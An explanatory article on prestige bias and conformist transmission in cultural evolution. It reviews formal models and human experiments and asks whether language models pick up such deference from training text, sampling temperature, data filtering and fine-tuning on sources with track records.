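# Do language models inherit prestige and conformity biases from human text?

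## What are prestige bias and conformist transmission?

Prestige bias and conformist transmission are two habits of social learning, in which people learn beliefs, skills and customs from others. People with a prestige bias prefer to copy those whom others admire and defer to. In conformist transmission, people are more likely to adopt the most common belief than its share of believers would predict. Both ideas come from cultural evolution, a field that uses mathematics from population genetics to study how beliefs and practices spread. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson did much of the early work on them.

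Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by imitating text that people wrote, so they may also pick up people's habits of deference. This raises the questions of whether the models also weigh a claim by who makes it and how many people make it, whether this comes from the human text or a later stage of training, and whether it makes their answers less reliable.

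Researchers in cultural evolution divide the reasons for adopting a belief into content biases and context biases. Under a content bias, the learner responds to what the belief says. For example, a rumour spreads because it is easy to remember, or a recipe because fat and sugar taste good. Under a context bias, the learner responds to who holds the belief, as in prestige bias, or to how many people hold it, as in conformist transmission, and would respond the same way to a different belief held by the same people. Papers in the field often call the person being copied a "model". They also use "demonstrator", which avoids confusion with language models and mathematical models.

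"Bias" here means a systematic weighting, which may or may not be an error. A patient who trusts a cardiologist over a neighbour about chest pain is biased in this sense, and is probably right to be. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) describes such biases as "rules of thumb" that spare people from examining all the information around them.

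### Copying in proportion and out of proportion

The baseline for defining conformism is unbiased transmission, in which a learner picks one person at random and adopts whatever that person believes. If 60% of the population holds a belief, the learner has a 60% chance of acquiring it, and if everyone learns this way, about 60% of the next generation will hold it too.

This learner sides with the majority more often than not, which many social psychologists would call conformity. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a paper on how migrants and host societies influence one another, uses the same example but counts transmission as conformist in the strict sense only when the chance of adoption is above 60%. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, apply the same test. They add that, in formal models, only the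 strict version is strong enough to keep neighbouring cultures distinct while people move between them.

Henrich and Boyd write the strict version as an equation:

q′ = q + D · q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

Here q is the belief's share among the demonstrators, and q′ is the probability that a learner adopts it, which is also its expected share in the next generation. D is the strength of conformism, from 0 to 1. The factor (2q − 1) makes the belief's expected share rise if more than half of the demonstrators hold it, fall if fewer than half do, and stay the same if exactly half do. The factor q(1 − q) makes this change smaller as the belief becomes nearly universal or nearly extinct.

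If q = 0.6 and D = 0, the learner adopts the belief with probability 0.6, as under unbiased transmission. With D = 1, the probability rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, to 0.648.

Boyd and Richerson derived the formula in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) for a learner who picks three people at random and adopts whatever at least two of them believe. All three hold the belief with probability q³, and exactly two hold it with probability 3q²(1 − q). The sum is 3q² − 2q³, which is what the equation becomes when D = 1. For q = 0.6, the sum is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. When D is between 0 and 1, the learner follows this majority rule with probability D and otherwise copies one person at random.

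Even at full strength (D = 1), conformist transmission has only a mild effect in one generation. When 60% of people hold a belief, about 35% of learners still adopt the minority belief. But over five generations, the majority's share rises from 60% to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%, whereas under unbiased transmission it would stay near 60%.

D = 1 is the maximum only for a learner who samples three people. If 60% of the population holds a view, a learner who copies the majority of five random demonstrators adopts it with probability 0.683, and larger samples raise that probability further. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* points out that the three-person version has a single conformity coefficient, whereas with larger samples the strength of conformism can depend on the size of the majority. For example, parents might copy a name that is slightly ahead of the others but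 hesitate once 80% of the people they meet are called Mary. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses another common formula, in which the probability of adopting belief A is xᶠ / (xᶠ + yᶠ), where x and y are the shares of A and its rival. An exponent f of 1 means unbiased copying, and anything above 1 is conformist. Even at f = 1.1, the belief that starts out more common eventually takes over completely.

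| Share of demonstrators holding the belief | Unbiased (D = 0) | D = 0.5 | D = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 38% | 35% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 62% | 65% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 94% |

Plotting any of these columns against the first gives a response curve, which shows the probability of adopting an answer at each level of support. The curve is a straight diagonal line for unbiased copying and S-shaped for conformist transmission, falling below the diagonal when support is under 50% and above it when support is over 50%.

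However, an S-shaped curve is not conclusive evidence of conformity, because other copying rules can produce one too. Acerbi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 individuals with two competing behaviours, ran ten different copying rules 1,000 times each, and tested whether an S-shaped curve or a straight line fitted the results better. The S-shaped curve fitted better for two rules with a built-in majority preference, but also for two rules without one. Under one of these, everybody copied at random from the same five individuals. A group of five tends to be more uniform than the population around it (two coin flips agree more often than ten do), so copying from it exaggerates whatever is common. Under the other, everybody preferred one behaviour and sometimes declined to copy its rival. Acerbi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what individuals prefer before they see any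 demonstrators, and checking whether they copy some demonstrators more than others. Copying from a favoured few is close to what a prestige bias produces, so conformity and prestige bias can be hard to tell apart in data on whole populations.

### Why selection might favour following the majority

Boyd and Richerson argue that conformism is useful by considering two habitats, each with its own best behaviour. Within each habitat, learning makes the better behaviour more common than the other, but migrants keep bringing the other in. A learner who copies one person at random will sometimes copy a recent migrant whose behaviour suits the other habitat. Favouring the common behaviour makes this mistake less likely, so genes that incline people to do so should spread.

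Following the majority can also help a learner because the majority's choice combines small amounts of evidence from many people. In the chapter *A Cultural Species*, Henrich imagines hunters who each have a 60% chance of noticing that blowguns slightly outperform bows. By Henrich's figure, a newcomer who copies the majority of ten hunters chooses the blowgun about 75% of the time (an exact calculation, with ties broken by a coin toss, gives 73%). Copying the majority helps most when a learner's own information is poor.

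Henrich and Boyd report an objection to the two-habitat argument that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby raised in a personal communication. Environments change over time as well as across space. Just after a change, the newly useful behaviour is rare and the outdated one is common. A conformist tendency strong enough to preserve differences between groups would also stop the newly useful behaviour from spreading. If so, it is much less obvious how the tendency could have evolved.

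Henrich and Boyd simulated a population in an environment that varies across both space and time. Each individual has one of 400 genotypes, which combine 20 degrees of reliance on social learning with 20 values of D, the strength of conformism. At the start, 99.99% of the population has no social learning and no conformism. In every generation, individuals copy a behaviour, then consult an imperfect cue from the environment, and keep what they copied only if the cue is unclear. Some then migrate, and individuals whose behaviour suits the local conditions survive slightly more often. Occasionally the environment changes and the other behaviour becomes the better one. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations, usually for 300,000 generations each.

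Conformism survived far more instability than Tooby's argument suggests. In the runs that varied the rate of change, D settled just below its maximum when the environment had between a 2% and a 20% chance of flipping each generation, and stayed above 0.8 until that chance reached about 40%. Reliance on social learning fell much sooner, from 67% of the time at a 2% chance of change to only 20% at a 30% chance. In unstable environments, the simulated individuals therefore seldom copied others, but when they did, they copied the majority.

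These figures may explain why the objection fails in the model. With a 30% chance of change, four-fifths of the population learns directly from the environment, and cues in these runs are right about 84% of the time. Within one generation of a flip, at least two-thirds of individuals should have found the new best behaviour themselves, so the majority that the next generation copies is already correct. When the environment changes less often, most individuals copy, and an outdated majority can last longer. But a flip then comes only once in fifty generations on average, so the short periods of error matter little compared with the long periods in which the majority is right.

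The reply has limits. D fell to near zero once the environment changed more than about 40% of the time, and it was below its maximum when nobody migrated. Henrich and Boyd call several of their assumptions unrealistic, including the restriction to two behaviours. More importantly, the result depends on individuals continuing to check the world for themselves; if everyone only copied, nothing would correct an outdated majority. A simulation can show that a habit would be beneficial under stated conditions, but experiments are needed to show whether people have it. Henrich and Boyd conclude only that if the model captures the conditions in which human social learning evolved, then a species that imitates as much as ours probably conforms as well.

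### Prestige as a shortcut to skill

Copying the majority gives every demonstrator equal weight, which wastes information when some people know far more than others. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) based a theory of social status on this point. If people differ in skill and others can acquire that skill by copying, selection should favour learners who pick out the best performers. But to copy anything difficult, a learner needs to be near a skilled person, ideally for a long time, and good teachers are scarce. So learners compete for access and offer deference in exchange, by running errands, bringing gifts, offering support and showing respect in public.

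Once many people defer in this way, newcomers can learn from the deference itself. A child or an immigrant who cannot yet tell good hunters from poor ones can see whom others listen to and wait upon. This gives a reasonable first guess at who is skilled, which takes almost no effort and can be revised later. Henrich adds in *A Cultural Species* that there is reason to trust this guess, because deferring means giving something up and people have little reason to do that for the unskilled. A preference for skill thus becomes a preference for people who seem generally popular.

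Henrich and Gil-White separate prestige from dominance, the other route to high rank. People yield to a dominant individual because they fear force, but they defer freely to a prestigious one because they want to be close and to learn. Dominance is common among social animals, whereas prestige depends on a capacity for accurate copying that is much more developed in humans. In *Dominance in humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich list institutional power among the settings where dominance and prestige tend to coexist. A head teacher or a chief surgeon, for example, can have both, and people may agree with them out of admiration, caution or some of each.

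Prestige is also distinct from the skill and success it stands in for. Someone choosing which archer to imitate might watch several of them shoot or ask how each has done in past hunts. Both provide competence cues, which are information about skill or track record in the relevant task, and copying whoever gets the best results is called success bias. The learner relies on prestige if they instead choose the archer whom other apprentices gather around. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, prestige is a fallback that is most useful when skill is hard to judge directly, as in hunting large animals, where any one day's catch depends heavily on luck.

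In *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of work on the theory, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) divide these shortcuts into first-order and second-order cues. First-order cues are features of the demonstrator, such as age, confidence, a suit, a job title or a degree from Oxford. Second-order cues are the attention, deference and imitation the demonstrator receives from other people. Confidence is easier to fake than other people's sustained attention. Titles are hard to classify because they often indicate both competence and general standing. "Professor of physics" is evidence of competence on a question about magnets, but mostly a mark of standing on a question about diets.

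That spillover from one subject to another is part of the theory. A learner seldom knows whether a great hunter succeeds because of tracking skill, a good bow, early nights or even a lucky charm. Copying everything can therefore be sensible, even if some of the habits are useless. For this reason, Henrich and Gil-White expected prestigious people to have influence outside their own field. Jiménez and Mesoudi find the original paper inconsistent on this point because it also treats prestige as domain-specific. They expect prestigious people to have more influence within their domain than outside it.

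Copying prestigious people helps learners only if prestige goes with skill, and the fieldwork that Jiménez and Mesoudi review is mixed on whether it does. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters with higher reputations had better aim, could draw stronger bows and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one research team found no link between men's importance in the village and their knowledge of medicinal plants. But the team asked villagers to name "important" men, and 72% of the nominations went to holders of formal positions, so the measure probably captured power as much as prestige. A different team found that good Tsimane hunters were more respected but had no more say in settling village disputes, where schooling and fluent Spanish counted for more. The researchers suspected that the respect was left over from a time when hunting mattered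 more, which would mean that prestige can outlast the usefulness of the skill that earned it.

### The language model as a learner

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Its first and largest stage of training uses an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The model predicts a hidden next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the correct token more probable next time. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful or correct. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of instructions it should follow and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and they reward it for completing tasks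 such as passing a program's tests. Here, an imitation-trained model is any model whose first and largest stage of training was text prediction, whatever came afterwards. A person or another program uses the finished model by giving it a prompt, the text to which it responds. A prompt can contain questions and instructions, as well as documents, search results or other people's answers, with or without source labels identifying who made each claim.

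Demonstrators can appear in a language model's training text or in its prompt, and the definitions apply most directly to the prompt. If only the source label on a claim changes, a shift in the model's answer reflects the source. Whether that shift is a prestige bias depends on whether the label conveys general standing or skill in the matter at hand. For conformist transmission, one prompt in which the model gives the majority's answer is weak evidence, because unbiased copying would often produce the same result. The test is whether the model adopts the majority's answer at a rate above the majority's share, across a range of shares, after accounting for the answer it would have given alone. The evolutionary arguments do not carry over in the same way, because a language model has no ancestors that survived by copying the right people. If it responds to status and numbers as people do,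 the explanation has to lie in its training.

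## Do people show these biases, and does their writing record them?

Language models can learn deference from human text only if people defer to others and their writing shows it. People clearly shift towards a group's answers. It is harder to establish whether they adopt a common answer at a higher rate than the share of the group that holds it, and whether they follow prestigious people when they have better information.

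### Asch's lines

The most famous evidence comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked students which of three lines matched a fourth. Asch (1955) reports in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that each group had seven to nine young men, and all but one were secretly working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, they all announced the same wrong answer. People matching lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 real participants gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in.

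Participants erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate stayed between 31% and 37% with larger majorities of up to fifteen. A single ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. *The power of social influence*, a recent replication with five confederates, found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when the researchers paid for correct answers. Its participants also went along with the group's view on political statements 38% of the time.

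All of this is conformity in the everyday sense, but it cannot reveal conformist transmission. When every demonstrator gives the same answer, an unbiased copier and a conformist copier will both adopt it every time. *Conformists and Mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2007) tries the reading most favourable to Asch, which counts the participant as one dissenting member of the group. Three opponents then make up 75% of the group, so random copying would produce their answer 75% of the time, but participants adopted it only 31.8% of the time. The paper does not conclude that people resist majorities, because Asch's participants could see the lines and their answers combine the group's influence with what they saw. Isolating how people respond to the number of people giving each answer requires divided groups of different sizes, and participants whose own opinion is either absent or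 known.

### Measuring the response curve

Efferson and colleagues tested how people choose when they have no private opinion to rely on. They had 70 students in Zürich choose repeatedly between a "red" and a "blue" technology. One paid better on average, about 38 points against 30, but payoffs varied too much for a single one to show which was better. Thirty students, in groups of five, saw their own payoffs. The other 40 saw no payoffs during the experiment and knew only how many of the five students in one of those groups had picked each colour.

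Afterwards, 28 of these 40 reported that they had tended to follow the majority. Their choices fitted the conformist formula well, with an estimated strength of conformism, D, of 0.38. On that estimate, when three of the five chose red, these students chose red about 75% of the time instead of 60%. The other 12 hardly responded to the numbers, on average. More conformist students tended to make more money, because the groups of five were learning and their majority was usually right. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether people would stop conforming if the majority were usually wrong.

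Most people who consult others already have some idea of the answer. Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, measured this initial opinion rather than excluding it. They ran four experiments on 255 people. In the most relevant one, 57 people judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles and rated their confidence. They then saw answers from four to twelve others and decided again.

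The response curve was S-shaped only when participants were unsure of themselves and saw many demonstrators. Even then, they became disproportionately likely to switch only when the majority was somewhat larger than the 50% assumed in formal models. Confident participants often kept their own answer when a large majority disagreed. But when Morgan and colleagues statistically separated the group's effect from that of the participant's first answer, the group's effect did have the conformist shape. So people may weigh numbers in a conformist way and still fail the strict test in their behaviour, because their own judgement counteracts the group's influence. Participants also relied on others more when a task was hard or when working out the answer cost them money. In three of the four experiments, they copied more when there were more demonstrators.

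Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, report a much higher share of conformists. They showed 74 people in Vancouver between two and six lines for three seconds and asked which was longest. Participants then saw the real answers of the others in their group of 5 to 11 and answered again. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's choices and counted anyone whose curve was steep enough as a conformist. By this measure, 97% were conformists. In a second experiment, the researchers always showed two lines and replaced some of the group's answers with random ones. The share of conformists was then 91%, or 85% without correcting for the random answers.

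These percentages are easy to misread because a curve can be steep without rising above the diagonal, which represents unbiased copying. With two options, the curve for all participants implies that someone who sees 80% of the group choose a line has a 59% chance of choosing it, rising to about 85% if the group is unanimous. Unbiased copying would give 80% and 100%. The figures are low partly because the analysis left out people who chose the same line before and after seeing the group, since the group's influence on them can't be determined. The result is clearer with six options, where a participant was as likely as not to choose a line that 35% of the group had picked, and almost certain to choose one that 80% had picked. Muthukrishna and colleagues explain that 35% is well above what chance would produce among six options, so it is better evidence than the same share would be between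 two. With two options, each extra group member raised the odds of switching to the majority by 28%, but group size made no detectable difference in the experiment with up to six.

The share of people who count as conformist therefore depends heavily on the definition. It was 70% in Zürich, based on the students' own description, and over 90% in Vancouver, based on the steepness of a curve. Morgan and colleagues give no share because they found a continuum from conformists to "mavericks". In all three studies, people varied widely in how they responded to numbers. The strict form of the bias appeared most clearly when people had little information of their own.

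### When people follow prestige

The evidence that people prefer to copy the prestigious is thinner, and Jiménez and Mesoudi describe it as mixed. In one experiment they review, by Atkisson and colleagues, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could copy the designs of four other people. They favoured designs that others had supposedly spent longest looking at, which is a prestige bias. In theory, they should have stopped using viewing times once they could see how well each design scored. Instead they used viewing times and scores about equally, although viewing times were unrelated to success. They may have grown used to the viewing times, the only cue available in the first two rounds.

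In other studies, content mattered more than the source. People liked a quotation equally well whether it was attributed to Vincent van Gogh or to an invented "Winston Perkins". They gave higher ratings to quotations that other people had found appealing with no name attached. When laypeople rated portraits, the attractiveness of the face affected their ratings and a museum's name made little difference. Art experts, however, rated portraits more highly when they believed that the Museum of Modern Art in New York owned them. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that people have little need to rely on prestige when a task is easy, doesn't matter to them or carries no reward for being right.

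The clearest support comes from a quiz with real stakes, reported in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020). The study recruited 269 people online, in groups of up to ten, to answer 100 two-choice questions on subjects such as geography and art history. Participants could answer a question themselves or take another player's answer. The study measured a player's prestige by how often others had copied them in the first round, so the measure came from the participants' own behaviour.

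In some groups, first-round copiers could see each other's scores, so being copied often was a sign of skill. Given a choice, second-round players in these groups strongly preferred seeing copy counts to seeing meaningless ID numbers, but they preferred the scores themselves when those were available. In groups where first-round copiers had seen only ID numbers, players leaned towards the copy counts, but not consistently enough to rule out chance. These results are close to what the theory predicts. But people made little use of prestige, copying on only about 14% of second-round questions even when the copy counts were informative. Skill could also easily go unnoticed. The three best players, who each scored over 90%, happened to be in groups that could not see scores, and others copied them only two, three and five times.

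*Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021), a follow-up with 397 people, tested whether prestige in one subject carries over to another by letting players choose between different kinds of copy count. Players preferred counts from the current question's topic, then counts from all topics, then counts from a different topic, and lastly a random number. So prestige carried over, but only when nothing more relevant was available. The topic-specific count was not always the better choice, because it drew on a quarter as many questions as the count from all topics, and for two of the four topics a player's overall first-round score predicted later success slightly better than their score on the topic itself.

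### Two models of prestige

Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, show that beliefs spread differently depending on whether learners go by first-order cues, such as a title, or by second-order cues, such as other people's attention. In their first model, each person k has a fixed prestige vₖ, and a learner picks that person to copy with probability

qₖ = vₖˢ / (v₁ˢ + v₂ˢ + … + vₙˢ)

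where n is the number of people and s is the strength of the prestige bias. If s = 0, the learner picks at random. Nakata and colleagues gave 10 people out of 100 a prestige of 10 and everyone else a prestige of 1. With s = 1, a learner copies each prestigious person with probability 10/190, or about 5%, and each ordinary person with probability 1/190, or about 0.5%.

The second model uses the same equation but replaces the fixed value with the number of times others have chosen that person. Everyone starts equal, but whoever happens to attract a few copiers early becomes more likely to attract others. Copying soon concentrates on a handful of people, although nobody in the model is more skilled than anyone else.

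Nakata and colleagues simulated both models with two competing beliefs and a small chance that anyone would switch at random. When random switches were rare, one belief took over in both models. When they were more frequent, at 1% per step, neither belief prevailed for long under fixed prestige. Under prestige based on attention, one belief still dominated, but its rival could suddenly displace it, because when one heavily copied person switched, most of the others followed. Nakata and colleagues attribute this to the very unequal distribution of prestige and expect that a fixed but equally lopsided distribution would have a similar effect.

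### What people write down

Most of the copying in these experiments would not show up in text. A list of quiz answers would look the same whether players had worked them out or copied them. People may also prefer to hide that they copied. In an earlier version of the quiz, few players used a button that offered to "copy" another player, and their comments suggested that the word reminded them of cheating. Brand and colleagues therefore relabelled the button "Ask Someone Else".

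Anthropologists' field reports show a similar gap, recording who had prestige much better than who learned from whom. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, a study of more than 1,000 ethnographic texts on leadership, from 60 cultures, found that prestige is associated with knowledge and skill. But it found little evidence that people preferentially copy prestigious people. This may be because earlier anthropologists were not interested in how people learn from one another.

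Written records also leave out private doubt. Some of Asch's participants who had gone along with the group told him in interviews that they had suspected the others were "sheep" following the first speaker, or that an optical illusion had fooled the others. A transcript of the experiment would show only that several people agreed about a line. All the participants who yielded also underestimated how often they had done so, so even their own written accounts would have understated it. To test for conformist transmission, researchers need to know how common a belief was among the people the learner observed and what the learner thought beforehand, and text seldom records either. Text does preserve repeated statements, but it usually doesn't show how many of the writers had checked the claim themselves.

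Writers' choices about what to repeat can also distort the record. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, points out that accounts of Asch's experiments usually present them as proof that people conform, although participants answered independently on about two-thirds of the critical trials. Someone who knew the experiments only from such accounts would overestimate how much people conform. The record can exaggerate prestige too, since people often misattribute quotations to famous figures.

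Citations are an exception, because a scientist who relies on earlier work is expected to name it. They also accumulate much as prestige does in Nakata and colleagues' second model. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of credit to go to scientists who already have it. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that if papers attract citations roughly in proportion to those they already have, a few will end up with a very large share. But even if readers ignored prestige, good papers would collect more citations than poor ones, so a lopsided distribution does not prove a bias.

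In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) separated the two explanations by looking at papers that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research. The appointment could not have improved papers that were already in print. After the appointment, the winners' papers gained citations compared with similar papers by other scientists, but the gain was small and short-lived. It was larger when a paper's quality was harder to judge, which is when, according to the theory, people rely on prestige.

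## How could learning to predict human text pass the biases on?

Text records people's deference unevenly, but a model trained on it could still pick up a bias in either of two ways. Training determines which claims the model absorbs and later repeats when nobody has named a source. It also determines how the model weighs sources named in a prompt, such as a professor, a stranger or nine people out of ten. A model can be biased in one of these ways without the other. For example, it could absorb claims in exact proportion to how often people wrote them and still side with every professor in its prompts.

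### What a perfect predictor absorbs

Suppose that a sentence in the training text ends with claim A in 60% of cases and claim B in 40%, and that nothing earlier in the text indicates which is coming. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever actually came next. If it gives A the probability p and B the rest, its average penalty is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

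which is lowest at p = 0.6. A model that was certain of A would do far worse, because the penalty would be infinite whenever B turned up. A perfect predictor therefore reproduces the shares in its data, which is unbiased transmission. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version. If a model learns from many experts, its ideal prediction is the average of theirs, so a model that answers in those proportions can't outperform the best of them.

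However, models often don't answer in those proportions. Software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called the temperature. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model still gives claim A 60% of the time. T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, so A's becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer, A, approaches 100%.

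Henrich and Boyd's rule raises a 60% share to at most 64.8%, which is the same effect as a temperature of about 0.66. Temperature adjusts probabilities by the exponent formula in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, with f equal to 1/T. A low temperature setting can therefore produce an S-shaped response curve even if the model has learned nothing about majorities.

Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data. They trained small models to predict moves in online chess games. At a temperature near zero, the models trained only on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. Each player makes different blunders, and the vote removes them, but it cannot remove a mistake that most players share. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass that rating, which Zhang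 and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in the data.

Sampling at a low temperature favours the most common wording, which may not express the most common belief, because one claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose writers express claim A in three wordings, each with a 20% share, and always express claim B in the same words. B's wording is then the most likely single string of tokens, at 40%. A temperature near zero would produce B almost every time, and a temperature of 0.5 would cut A's share from 60% to 43%.

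A claim's share of the text is also different from the share of people who believe it. A news agency report that 500 websites reprint counts 500 times unless the developer removes duplicates, and people who never write anything aren't counted. Human deference also affects the shares before training starts. If people like to repeat what famous scientists say, those scientists' claims will fill more of the text, and a model that copies the text in exact proportion will repeat them more often. The model will then have inherited the effects of people's prestige bias, even though it doesn't itself favor a claim because of who made it.

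### How real models handle contradictions

Real models are imperfect predictors, but some recent experiments come close to the ideal. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) gave four small models further training on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as which university they had attended. The researchers then tracked how a model's prediction changed through its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. In a version trained without the contradictions, the prediction became steadily more certain. In the version trained on both stories, it did the same until the last few layers, where the uncertainty rose towards 1 bit. That is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, as one would expect if the model had learned both stories about equally well.

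In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether correct answers have an advantage. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The largest model had 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A perfect predictor would give the two solutions equal probability. When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the possible errors. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got only 49%. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, although the correct solution kept a small advantage under a different kind of false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication.

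When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, their frequency mattered a great deal. If they made up 60% of the text, the model ranked the wrong solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. These figures measure how often the wrong solution ranked higher, not how much probability it received, so they cannot show whether the model exaggerated the majority. They suggest that training on prediction alone does little to counter a widespread, consistent error. Random errors do worse because the model cannot predict which one will appear. This difference is a content bias, since it depends on the form of the errors.

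### How developers tilt the shares

Developers usually discard pages that look low-quality, and they may train the model on some collections several times. Even before the model has learned anything, both choices give higher-status sources a larger share of the training text than they have in what people wrote.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describes an early example. The company trained a filter to tell raw web pages from reference collections, including Wikipedia and books, and used it to favour pages that resembled those collections. Another of the collections consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had voted up. In Jiménez and Mesoudi's terms, the polished style of an encyclopedia is a first-order cue, and votes on Reddit are a second-order one. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times on average, but covered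 less than half of the filtered web pages.

Repetition of this kind can make a minority claim the more common one in training. Suppose 60 web pages make claim A and 40 encyclopedia articles make claim B. If the model sees each web page once and each article three times, it sees A 60 times and B 120 times, and a perfect predictor will give B a probability of 67%. This is the first of Nakata and colleagues' two models, with prestige fixed at 3 for encyclopedias and 1 for everything else. The weighting may be sensible, because encyclopedias are usually more accurate than random web pages. But a filter that judges pages by their style will also let through well-written falsehoods. When a chatbot repeats the encyclopedia's version, its apparent deference may come from the developer's choice of weights.

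### Three routes to weighing sources

None of this explains how a model would respond to a source label in a prompt. A model can respond to a label without deferring to the source. If claim A appears in 90% of newspaper articles and 30% of forum posts, and there are equally many of each, its overall share is 60%. But a perfect predictor should give it 90% after a newspaper headline, because it is predicting what a newspaper would print. A model is weighing the source only if it answers a question differently because a newspaper made the claim, even when the answer isn't supposed to be a newspaper article. Training could produce that response in at least three ways.

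In *imitated deference*, the model copies the deference shown by people in its training text. For example, someone on a health forum writes that their cardiologist disagrees, and the next person backs down. A model that predicts such exchanges well will also back down when a prompt mentions a cardiologist, whether or not the cardiologists in its training text were right. This bias could be weaker than people's own, because most copying is never written down, or stronger if writers exaggerate how much people defer.

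Through *learned reliability*, a model could come to favor some sources even if nobody in the text defers to them. Some sources agree with the rest of the text more than others do, and tracking this improves the model's predictions. The model therefore learns to weigh a claim by its source's record, much as a person uses a competence cue. But that record measures agreement with other text, which matches accuracy only when the other text is correct.

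Models learn *token copying* because text is repetitive. A name that appears in one paragraph, for example, will probably appear in the next. Components known as induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it, regardless of the source's status or whether the claim is true. An answer that appears nine times in a prompt gives them nine occurrences to copy from. The result would look like conformity, but it would depend on how often the answer appears, not on how many people gave it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that merely repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse a model's preference for a more credible one. This fits token copying, though other explanations are possible.

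A model could use all three routes at once, but each on its own predicts something different:

| Test | Imitated deference | Learned reliability | Token copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a higher-status label to the same claim | More adoption where writers usually defer | More adoption where such sources usually agreed with other text | No change |
| Repeat the claim word for word from the same source | Little change | Little change | More adoption |
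| Give a source with a meaningless name a good record in training | No preference for it | Preference for it | No change |
| Train further on text in which a favoured kind of source is usually contradicted | Little change, unless people in the text stop deferring | Preference shrinks or reverses | No change |

### Giving invented sources a track record

The last two rows of the table require control over the training text. Researchers get this control by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of documents they wrote or generated.

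Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran an early test on the base model of GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. For the remaining 20, the model saw only the two outlets' accounts, and the researchers then asked it what those chatbots did.

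| Share of unlabelled descriptions that matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's account of a new chatbot |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

No human writer had ever deferred to TechNews, so its influence must have come from its record. The model gave TechNews's account 92% of the time, more than the outlet's 75% accuracy justified. This gap may be only weak evidence about the model's training, because a model that always gives its most likely answer turns a slight preference into near-total agreement, as in the temperature example. The test was also easy, since the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, early results were inconclusive.

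In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) asked whether a source's record also changes how much a model later learns from it. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. The training text contained definitions of the aliases (e.g. "xyz" means Cleopatra) and separate questions and answers about the people (e.g. xyz was a queen). Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. The reliable tag appeared only on definitions that fitted the answers, and the unreliable tag only on definitions that didn't.

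In a second stage, the model saw correct definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them. When later asked about the new people, it did better on those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but appeared consistently across 20 repetitions with different random tags and aliases. The model had learned more from a source that had been useful before, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for doing so.

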